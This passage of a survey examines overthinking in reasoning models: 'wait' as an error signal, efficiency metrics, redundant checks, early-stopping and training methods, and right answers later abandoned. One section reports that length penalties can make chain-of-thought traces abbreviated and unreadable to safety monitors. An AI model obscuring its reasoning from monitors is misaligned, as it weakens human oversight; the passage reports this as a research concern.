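"Wait" kept its connection with mistakes as it became more common in OLMo-3, which suggests that its growth was not pure habit. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose this connection. Their evidence came from the test with planted arithmetic errors, which measured how often "wait" followed an error (the hit rate, HR) and how often it followed correct steps (the false-alarm rate, FA).

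Both rates rose during zero-RL, which could mean that the model had become better at telling errors from correct steps, or simply quicker to write "wait" after anything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It assumes that every passage gives the model some amount of evidence of an error. The amounts follow one bell curve for correct passages and another, shifted upward, for passages with errors. The word appears whenever the evidence passes a threshold. With $z$ as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$, the two measures are

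$$d'=z(\mathrm{HR})-z(\mathrm{FA}),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\mathrm{HR})+z(\mathrm{FA})\big].$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. At zero, "wait" would appear equally often after errors and correct steps. The criterion $c$ gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a lower value means that the word comes more readily. For "wait" alone, the calculation goes as follows:

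| | HR | FA | $z(\mathrm{HR})$ | $z(\mathrm{FA})$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.073 | −0.845 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.634 | −0.662 | 1.30 | 0.01 |

Kou and colleagues report 1.29 for the last $d'$; the difference is due to rounding. If the threshold alone had moved, far enough to produce 25.4% false alarms, the hit rate would have risen to just 54%. If sensitivity alone had improved, false alarms would have dropped to about 13%. So the model got better at distinguishing errors and needed less evidence before it wrote the word.

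The reward plausibly explains both changes. Catching a mistake can turn a failed attempt into a successful one, so training favors a "wait" that comes after an error. A needless "wait" doesn't lower the reward as long as the answer stays right and fits within the length limit, and training reinforces it along with the rest of a successful response.

The lower threshold may be specific to zero-RL. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 Think, which was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, the criterion for any reflection marker rose slightly, from −0.20 to −0.05, and sensitivity hardly changed. Using "wait" as a warning sign therefore requires calibrating it for each model version. Planted arithmetic slips are also probably easier to notice than a bad choice of method.

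### How a judge model reversed the trend

Counting "wait" can't establish how often OLMo-3 revised its work, so Kou and colleagues used judge models to measure revision. One judge, Qwen2.5-7B, measured a decrease in revision where the human experts found an increase.

This judge had seemed to agree fairly well with the experts. Its kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.64, not far below the 0.71 of the judge that got the direction right. But by the experts' labels, only 1.3% of the base model's sentences were revisions. This judge reported about 26%, as a judge would if it wrongly flagged a quarter of the other sentences. The group had also oversampled sentences with markers and then reweighted the sample, so each ordinary sentence stood for many others. A few errors on ordinary sentences could therefore badly distort the estimated rate without lowering the agreement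 score much.

In an earlier audit of 59 sentences, the same judge had a kappa of 0.19, partly because the sample contained so few revisions. Kou and colleagues removed the revision rates from their main findings, following a rule they had set beforehand. The experts' own estimate for the trained model is 15.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. Actual revision probably did increase along with the word, but the audit can't show by how much.

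### Training method and model size

Hwang, Heo and colleagues found in *Oops, Wait* (January 2026) that the role of such words varied much more with training method than with model size. They compared three 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B was trained on only about 1,000 of R1's traces. The third, QwQ-32B, was trained with both fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. The group recorded the probability each model gave these words at the start of a new paragraph, where a trace often changes direction, instead of counting how often the words appeared.

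In R1-Distill, "wait" had an average probability of 15.4% in traces that ended in a right answer and 25.8% in those that ended in a wrong one. The gap was much smaller in s1.1, at 8.2% and 10.5%. In QwQ, the word most associated with wrong answers was "alternatively". The words most associated with wrong answers were almost the same across the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of R1-Distill, with "wait" at the top each time. This fits the idea that models inherit the word from their training text, but all three sizes were trained on similar traces, so the result is not evidence about zero-RL at larger scales.

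Hard problems probably lead to both more "waits" and more mistakes, so the association with wrong answers doesn't mean that "wait" causes them. Hwang and colleagues therefore also looked at what followed the word. They used a form of forced answering to measure the probability of the correct answer at many points in a trace. In traces that reached the right answer, that probability tended to rise in one sudden jump. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall", since by then the model is mostly confirming its result.

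The model trained on 1,000 traces wrote about 1.5 times as many "rethink" waits as R1-Distill. But R1-Distill's were roughly four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer within the next 384 tokens. The model apparently learned the word from a thousand examples, but not when to use it. The evidence is correlational, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, and the amount of data may not be the only cause. Hu and colleagues note in their fine-tuning study that the s1 work started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which had probably already gone through reinforcement learning, rather than from the base model.

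## The "2 + 3" example and text written after the answer

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) gives the best-known example of overthinking. When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from the Qwen family, reached 5 within 39 tokens, then wrote another 862. The full response contained 13 solutions. The model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, solved an equation, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic would change the result.

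In the comparison, the reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens to answer "2 + 3" as the conventional models did. This example doesn't show how often models keep writing after the answer on real problems, or whether the extra text ever helps.

### Outcome and process efficiency

To measure the excess, Chen and colleagues had a second model split each response into solutions, meaning stretches of text that state an answer. Their first measure, *outcome efficiency*, is the share of a response that the model had written when it first reached the right answer:

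$$E_{\text{outcome}}=\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1\frac{a_1}{L_1}+c_2\frac{a_2}{L_2}+\cdots+c_N\frac{a_N}{L_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $a_i$ is the number of tokens up to the first right answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if the response contains a right answer and 0 if it doesn't. For the "2 + 3" example, outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

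A second solution by a different method might be worth something even if the first was right. *Process efficiency* therefore counts the tokens $D_i$ in every solution that uses a method not yet seen in the response, whether or not its answer is right:

$$E_{\text{process}}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{D_1}{L_1}+\frac{D_2}{L_2}+\cdots+\frac{D_N}{L_N}\right)$$

GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven methods. The first solution by each method took 39, 109, 39, 29, 29, 19 and 59 tokens, which add up to 323, so process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%.

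On ordinary test problems, the waste was less extreme:

| Test and model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-school problems, QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| Elementary-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| MATH-500, QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
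| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.3-70B (conventional) | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness of outcome efficiency. A wrong response scores 0, so a model that always writes one solution gets a score equal to its accuracy. Llama therefore looks much more efficient than DeepSeek-R1, even though it gets a quarter of the problems wrong.

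The measure also relies on an answer key that the model doesn't have. Any check after a right answer lowers the score, even if the check was sensible.

In more than 92% of responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was already right. The models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. On the two easiest levels of MATH-500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions and R1 4.6, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on the two hardest. However, an easy problem takes fewer tokens to solve again, and total length still rose with difficulty.

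### How much text follows the answer

More recent models still write a great deal after reaching the answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, examined five reasoning models on five sets of mathematics and science problems. Depending on the model, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer.

To locate that point, they split each trace into steps of roughly a paragraph and forced the model to give a trial answer at each step. The "golden step" is the earliest one at which the trial answer matches the model's final answer. Unlike outcome efficiency, this measure doesn't need an answer key, so it also covers traces that end in a wrong answer.

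The figure is best read as an upper limit on the amount of text that made no difference. If a trial answer matches at one step, changes at the next, and later changes back, the text that changed it back still counts as coming after the answer. A trial answer can also match by luck. GPQA-Diamond, one of the five sets, has four answer choices per question, so a random guess would match about a quarter of the time.

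Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked instead for the first line of each response that contained the right answer. In more than half of the correct responses to MATH-500, the models kept writing after that line. In one example, a model reached the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. Qwen3-8B did not do substantially better on this measure than a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, so greater ability doesn't seem to prevent the extra text.

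### Checks that change nothing

Length alone doesn't show whether the text after an answer changes that answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. They had a language model mark every line of a trace that stated a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the one before it.

In more than 90% of cases, the next candidate answer either stayed right or repeated the same wrong answer. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, depending on the model.

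These results cover only what happens after the first candidate answer, so they leave out any "Wait" that catches a mistake in a calculation before an answer appears. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, also looked at this earlier part of the trace. They had GPT-5 label every step of traces by four models, separating "rethinks", which change the approach, from "rechecks", which verify an existing result.

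Steps that reflected on earlier work often made up a third or more of a trace. In Qwen3-8B, about 40–58% of these steps were rechecks, and 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. So checks of intermediate results mostly change nothing either. But the exceptions are not negligible, since at those rates a trace with 20 rechecks would contain one to three that found an error.

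On graph problems, a model can check too much without writing much after the answer. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, gave models networks of up to 160 nodes and asked, for example, for the size of the largest group in which every node connects to every other. QwQ-32B's outcome efficiency was always above 88%, higher than on mathematics, probably because the model can't be sure which group is largest until it has searched the whole network. They averaged only over responses that contained the right answer, which avoids the problem with Llama's score.

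The traces still contained many self-checks. The group split the traces at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", where next-token entropy tends to be high, and used Qwen2.5-72B to classify each segment. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the self-checks found an error. The group calls this self-checking ineffective and attributes most of the overthinking on these problems to it.

That conclusion seems too harsh if the true rate is anywhere near 30%. A check that finds a mistake one time in four does so far more often than the rechecks in mathematics. Models make many slips when they follow a long procedure over a large network, so checks have more to find. But the rate depends on a single judge model, and Kou and colleagues' experience with a smaller judge from the same family is a reason for caution.

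### What reflective examples teach a model

If later candidates rarely change the answer, it is odd that training on traces full of them works so well. To test whether the later candidates help, Kang and colleagues collected correct traces that contained the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting every trace after the first right answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each set, using 28 million tokens each time.

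The version with six statements covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the version with one, because its longer traces used up the tokens faster. It still produced better models. With traces from Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 4.05 points higher on average. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15.

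The models apparently didn't learn to correct themselves by seeing corrections. When the researchers varied the share of examples in which a wrong answer was corrected, from none to all, accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points and showed no trend. The models also didn't become more likely to replace a wrong candidate answer with a right one. Gandhi and colleagues found something similar with Countdown puzzles, where example traces that ended in wrong answers were as useful as correct ones.

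Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated solutions show the model several ways to solve the same problem. That is plausible, since later solutions sometimes use new methods, but the researchers didn't test it by comparing varied solutions with mere repetition. They found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, which raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of later text grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

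### When is a check worth its tokens?

A check that changes nothing isn't necessarily wasted, because the model has to run it before anyone can know whether it will find a mistake.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's candidate answer is right 95% of the time. A check repairs 60% of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones. On 10,000 problems:

- 9,500 answers start out right. The check spoils 95 of them and leaves 9,405.
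- 500 answers start out wrong. The check repairs 300 of them.
- 9,705 answers end up right, so accuracy rises from 95% to 97.05%.

The check reduces the number of wrong answers by 41%, from 500 to 295. Yet it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right on only 395 of the 10,000 problems. On the other 96% or so, it would look like it only confirmed the first answer. Even a perfect check would confirm 95% of the answers, because 95% were already right. A high confirmation rate therefore mostly reflects good first answers.

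In general, if $p$ is the share of candidates that are right, $r$ the share of errors that a check repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the gain in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,s.$$

Whether the gain is worth having depends on what the check costs and how much a mistake matters. If each check takes 1,000 tokens, checking all 10,000 answers takes 10 million tokens and yields 205 more right answers, or about 49,000 tokens for each. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each extra right answer costs 49 cents. That is well worth paying if a mistake would waste an hour of an engineer's time, but not for a trivial question such as one in a pub quiz.

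Repeating the check quickly becomes expensive. If every check had the same rates of repairing and spoiling answers, the results would be as follows:

| Check | Accuracy afterwards | Gain in points | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.05% | 2.05 | 49,000 |
| Second | 97.85% | 0.80 | 125,000 |
| Third | 98.16% | 0.31 | 321,000 |

Even this is optimistic, because an error that survives one check is probably harder to notice than the average error, and Chen and colleagues found that later solutions often repeat earlier methods.

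The data from Kang and colleagues allow a similar calculation for real models. On MATH-500, they measured accuracy and reasoning length both before and after the first candidate. The last column below divides the tokens written after it by the gain in accuracy:

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
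| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% | 93.9% | 1,039 | 386 | 13,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,522 | 2,345 | 45,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 2,241 | 2,194 | 69,000 |
| Magistral-Small | 94.0% | 97.0% | 3,547 | 5,936 | 198,000 |

Qwen3-8B's later text seems useful here, since it removed two-thirds of the errors. Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, wrote roughly 15 times as much later text as gpt-oss-20b for the same 3-point improvement. Both models probably confirmed most of their answers, so counting confirmations would reveal little about this difference.

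These gains may be somewhat overstated. Human reviewers judged about 6% of the extracted candidates to be wrong, for example because the line didn't contain an answer. If an intermediate number is mistaken for a first answer, the real answer that follows will look like a correction.

A more direct test is to stop the model at its first candidate answer. Kang and colleagues did this to Qwen3-8B, using a small model to detect the candidate. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.0 points, less than the 5.2-point gap between first and final answers in the table. Across all five problem sets, accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average, close to the average gap of 3.5. The two results can still differ widely on a single set, such as AIME 2024, where the gap was 0.4 points but stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2.

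Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, define overthinking as continuing to reason after the marginal return has fallen below a chosen threshold. In the invented example, a user could reasonably want the first check and regard the third as overthinking, although both would nearly always confirm the answer.

They also compared the same model's answers with and without a reasoning trace. On first-grade word problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B from 97.4% to 100% and the average response length from 47 words to 320. On GSM8K, a set of harder school problems, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.5% and average length from 118 words to 1,022. Although the GSM8K responses were longer, reasoning added fewer words per additional right answer there, about 5,400 compared with about 10,700 on the first-grade problems.

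### Stopping early

Stopping the model at the right moment could prevent most of the text written after the answer, but a program has to estimate when that moment has come. Some methods use a probe on the model's internal activity, while many use only the text and the model's trial answers.

Simple rules for stopping a model early do badly. Min and colleagues applied two of them to completed traces. One rule stops the model when its confidence in a trial answer exceeds 95%, and the other when three trial answers in a row agree. The confidence rule would have stopped the model on a wrong answer 44% of the time, and the agreement rule 64% of the time.

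In 42% of the wrong stops under the confidence rule and 55% under the agreement rule, the full trace reached the right answer. Multiplying these averages by each rule's average rate of wrong stops suggests that the confidence rule would have turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a fifth of all stops, and the agreement rule in roughly a third.

This is compatible with the finding that models rarely change their answers, because Kang and colleagues waited until the model gave an answer without being forced to. A forced answer can come at any point, including while the model is still working and the answer is little more than a guess, so three identical forced answers don't mean that the reasoning is finished.

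Min and colleagues tested a published method that stops the reasoning once consecutive trial answers agree. It saved 91% of the tokens, but the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Their own method, PUMA, waits until the latest step largely repeats the one before it, then requires trial answers that are both confident and stable, with a fallback for long stretches of repetition. PUMA reduced tokens by 26.2% on average with almost no change in accuracy. That reduction is only about half of the text that follows the golden step, which suggests that a cautious rule must leave much of that text in place.

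Another approach treats "Wait" as a sign that the model may be done. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) noticed that Qwen3-32B often wrote "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But" just after it could first have given the right answer. This fits Hwang and colleagues' description of "recall" waits, which come after the model has its answer. When one of these words appears, Xiang and Ji's method prompts the model to rate from 0 to 100 whether its reasoning so far is sufficient. In the main experiments, the reasoning was stopped only at a score of 100.

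Across three Qwen3 models, stopping early based on the self-rating shortened responses by 28.9% to 34.9%, while average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped significantly when the researchers accepted lower ratings, so the self-rating seems useful mainly when it is at its highest. The method also cut the average wait on MATH-500 from 3.1 seconds without early stopping to 1.9. A rival method that repeatedly forced trial answers also shortened responses, but it raised the wait to 4.2 seconds.

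Huang and colleagues argue that models can already stop reasoning at the right point, but that ordinary sampling, which follows a single trace, hides this ability. Their search keeps several partial traces, extends each of them, and retains those whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. When the end-of-reasoning marker appeared among the likely continuations of a retained trace, it tended to rank first. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% with the search and 84% with ordinary sampling, and its responses were about a quarter shorter with the search.

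The result shows that short, correct traces are among the model's more probable outputs. It is weaker evidence that a model partway through one long trace has a usable signal that it is finished, because the search compares several traces and discards the worse ones. Response length also excludes the discarded traces, so a shorter response from the search doesn't necessarily mean less computation.

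### Training on shorter traces

Training can make the reduction in tokens permanent. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own responses with the redundant solutions removed, which cut its output on MATH-500 by 48.6% without losing accuracy. Huang and colleagues developed SAGE, a method that extends traces by whole steps instead of single tokens, and mixed its responses into reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, two of every eight training responses came from SAGE. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model used 2,141 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 3,871, and its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93%.

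Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, tried to remove one cause of overthinking. Rewarding a right answer also reinforces whatever the model writes after that answer, which matters if such text is more common in right responses than in wrong ones. When they applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, successful responses repeated their answer more often than failed responses to the same problem. As training went on, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the first right answer.

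Their remedy is to edit correct responses during training. A program finds the first sentence where the correct answer appears, then looks for a nearby point where the model can close its reasoning properly and still give that answer. It deletes the reasoning after that point and has the model write a new final solution. An edited response that passes these tests scores 1, an unedited correct response scores 0, and a wrong response scores −1.

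Suppose a group contains four right responses and a successful edit of each. The average score is 0.5, so the edited responses get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. Applied to the whole of each original, the −1 would also discourage the reasoning that led to the right answer, which the edit shares. The researchers therefore leave the shared part of the original out of the update, so only the text after the cut is penalized. They report shorter reasoning with no loss of performance in mathematics, science questions and coding.

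Shorter traces are not always better. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that, under several methods of controlling length, accuracy in both mathematics and coding was highest at an intermediate length. The most common answer across many samples kept getting more accurate as length increased, even after the accuracy of a single sample had stopped improving or begun to fall. Longer traces may therefore still help a user who samples many answers and picks the most common one.

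### Length penalties and monitoring

A blunter way to shorten traces is to subtract from the reward for every token the model writes. This can make the trace harder for people to understand. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a task in which a model tracks coin flips. When the length penalty conflicted with the task, the model began abbreviating, and the researchers could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about. Penalties that did not conflict with the task left the reasoning readable.

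OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise lists length penalties among the reasons to expect traces to become less useful for detecting misbehavior. A uniform penalty discourages words before the answer as much as words after it, and a monitor may need the earlier words to see how the model reached its answer. Cutting only the text after the answer removes repeated checks but leaves the earlier reasoning in full sentences.

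## When further thinking turns a right answer wrong

When a model keeps reasoning after it reaches an answer, it usually keeps that answer, but sometimes it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking, as opposed to verbose overthinking, where the extra text doesn't change the answer. They measured both in seven open-weight models, five on questions with images and two on text alone.

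### Following the answer through a trace

The group let each model write a complete trace, then split it into steps at the line breaks. They cut the trace before the first step and after every step, and used forced answering at each cut by adding "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. A second model extracted the answer from the text that followed.

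The earliest cut that gives the right answer marks the minimum reasoning that the model needed on that question. Suppose the right answer is 42 and a five-step trace gives these forced answers:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 38 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 43 |

The model reached the right answer, 42, in one step. It then switched from right to wrong twice (42 to 40, and later 42 to 43) and from wrong to right once (40 to 42). Because the full trace ends at 43, it counts as harmful overthinking. If it had ended after step 4, it would have counted as verbose, even though the model had switched to 40 along the way.

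Caldarella and colleagues counted such moves between neighboring cuts and found that a noticeable share went from right to wrong. They also report that the chance of still being right fell steeply after the first right answer, to about 20% roughly 100 steps later. Few traces can have contributed to the 20% figure, since the average trace with images had only about 17 steps. Traces that long were probably on problems the model was struggling with anyway.

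### How often models lose the right answer

The harmful rate is the share of all questions that a model got right at some cut but wrong at the end. The table gives it for three of the six image benchmarks: AI2D (science diagrams), MathVista (mathematics with images) and MMStar (general questions about images).

| Model | AI2D | MathVista | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
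| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 11.9% | 13.7% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 14.2% | 12.3% |

The rates were higher for the two models the group tested on text. Qwen3 lost the right answer on 22.1% of GPQA's science questions, and Intern-S1 on 20.3%. Both lost it on 33.3% of AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

Caldarella and colleagues also report that stopping every trace at its first right answer would greatly raise accuracy, for example from 58.3% to 91.7% for Qwen3 on AIME 2025. This is the same finding in another form, because the gain comes entirely from answers that the model found and then lost. They note that stopping this way requires knowing the right answer in advance.

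As in the study by Min and colleagues, a forced answer can be right by luck. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 126 steps, so the experimenters forced more than 100 answers to a typical four-choice question, and only one had to be right. A model that wavered between the choices would almost certainly give the right one at some point. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) suggests that such wavering is common. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, forced answers briefly changed and then reverted about three times per trace.

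Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most when there are few choices, but they found the opposite. In the image experiments, when the model had been right at some point, it ended up wrong on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice questions. That is a good argument against pure guessing, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for chance, since free-form problems may also be harder and take longer. On text, traces for the free-form AIME problems were about three times as long as those for GPQA, which gave the models more opportunities to reach the right answer and then abandon it.

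Repeating the forced answer several times at each cut would help distinguish a real decline from a lucky answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this and records the fraction of correct answers at each point. If a model is right nine times out of ten halfway through and twice out of ten at the end, it has become less accurate. But if it is right twice out of ten at both points, a single right answer halfway through was probably luck.

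*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a manual check of 80 cases in which R1-32B's answer to an AIME problem went from right to wrong with more reasoning. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly abandoned a correct answer. In another 16 it drifted to a different approach, and in the remaining 10 its output degraded.

Arithmetic slips seem to cause few of the losses. In the image experiments, Caldarella and colleagues had a judge model compare the last correct cut with the final text. Calculation errors were not the largest category for any model on any benchmark, and misreadings of the image and faulty logic were far more common. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then switched to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

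R1-VL still did better with reasoning than without it on MathVerse, another set of visual mathematics problems. It scored 26.2% when it had to answer at once and 52.8% with its full traces. On a further 15.7% of the problems, it reached the right answer during its reasoning but gave a wrong final answer.

### Whether shorter traces solve the problem

If a model reasons less, it has fewer chances to abandon a right answer. Caldarella and colleagues tested this by stopping a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps:

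| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

They conclude that early stopping removes wasted text but makes harmful overthinking more common. The second claim is doubtful because accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions on which the model was right at some point, and cutting the same traces shorter can't increase that share. Yet it rises from 76.6% without early stopping to 82.7% under the five-step rule. They may have sampled new traces or averaged the columns differently. The drop in accuracy still shows that the rule didn't rescue more right answers than it cut off.

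The group also compared two separately trained models. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, wrote 11.2 steps on average, and VL-Rethinker, which was trained to think more, wrote 23.4. DualMind-VLM had a lower harmful rate (8.6% against 11.1%), mainly because it found fewer right answers that it could then lose, but its accuracy was almost the same (66.3% against 66.6%).

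### Signs of doubt in wrong traces

Recognizing harmful reasoning as it happens would be more useful than setting a general limit on length. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for verbal signs of harmful reasoning in 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model, 32 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Because wrong traces tend to be longer, the researchers sorted the traces into five groups by length and compared right and wrong traces within each group.

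Wrong and right traces differed most clearly in recomputation, measured by counting numbers that appeared three or more times in calculations. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 such events per 100 words and right traces had 4.9. In the next group the figures were 9.9 and 5.2, and the gap disappeared only in the longest group. Wrong traces also contained somewhat more statements of contradiction, such as "can't be right", but these were rare in both.

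Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" appeared about 0.5 times per 100 words in both right and wrong traces. So in this model, "wait" was almost useless for predicting whether a trace was right after controlling for length. Hwang and colleagues found a higher probability of "wait" in the wrong traces of R1-Distill, but they did not compare traces of equal length.

Even the large gap in recomputation doesn't show that going back over a number causes mistakes. Comparing traces of equal length removes the effect of length, but not that of the problem. Suppose a model writes 100 traces of the same length on each of two problems:

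- On an easy problem, 90 traces are right, and every trace recomputes 5 times per 100 words.
- On a hard problem, 10 traces are right, and every trace recomputes 15 times per 100 words.

Right traces then average 6 recomputations per 100 words and wrong ones average 14, although recomputing made no difference on either problem. Comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem would remove this effect. Lee and colleagues had 32 traces per problem, enough to try this.

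The error could also come first and cause the doubt. A model that makes a mistake early will later get results that contradict each other, which gives it a reason to recompute and note the contradictions. In that case, suppressing the doubt would remove a chance to fix the error.

### Penalizing only the harmful part

Lee and colleagues also changed the training. Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a wrong response the same negative signal, including the tokens leading to a right answer that the model later abandoned. Their method, DASH, splits a response at each point where the model states an answer and treats the segments differently.

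Suppose a trace states a wrong answer, then the right one, then the right one again, and finally a wrong one:

1. The text before the first stated answer gets a weak positive signal, because the trace did reach the right answer at some point.
2. The text leading from the wrong answer to the right one gets a full positive signal.
3. The text that merely repeats the right answer gets a smaller positive signal, which shrinks further with each repetition.
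4. The text leading to the final wrong answer gets a negative signal that grows toward its end.

The whole response also earns partial credit, which is larger if the model abandoned the right answer late. The version for Dr. GRPO, the length-corrected form of GRPO, omits the growing penalty.

Adding DASH raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48% with GRPO and from 58.13% to 59.45% with Dr. GRPO. These gains were small and uneven. With Dr. GRPO, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.3% on AIME 2024 but fell from 50.3% to 47.5% on AIME 2025. On Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, adding DASH to GRPO raised accuracy by 4.1 points.

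The model trained with DASH switched approaches 41% less often than the model trained with Dr. GRPO alone, and used 14% fewer words such as "wait". But it noted contradictions 13% more often, and its responses were just as long. Accuracy improved while this form of self-doubt became more common, which suggests that doubt is not harmful in itself.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

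Length, like doubt, is hard to interpret because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 responses into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short responses and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. A long trace therefore suggests a wrong answer in some models but means little in others.

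Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning length by varying it on the same questions. In the "natural" setup, they sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank. In the "controlled" setup, they used token budgets and phrases such as "think harder" to ask for more or less reasoning.

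One of their tasks is almost trivial. The model has to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code. The answer is always 2. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without extended reasoning but fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With the code, it fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. In the traces, the model considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

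DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped even further, from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, when the prompt contained five misleading statements. But this happened only in the natural setup, not when the experimenters asked for longer reasoning. Perhaps R1's responses became long because the reasoning had already gone wrong, and the length didn't cause the errors. However, the requested budgets changed the actual length only modestly, so the experiment may have missed a real effect. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both setups, which is much stronger evidence that the additional reasoning itself reduced accuracy.

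In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely corrected the problem.

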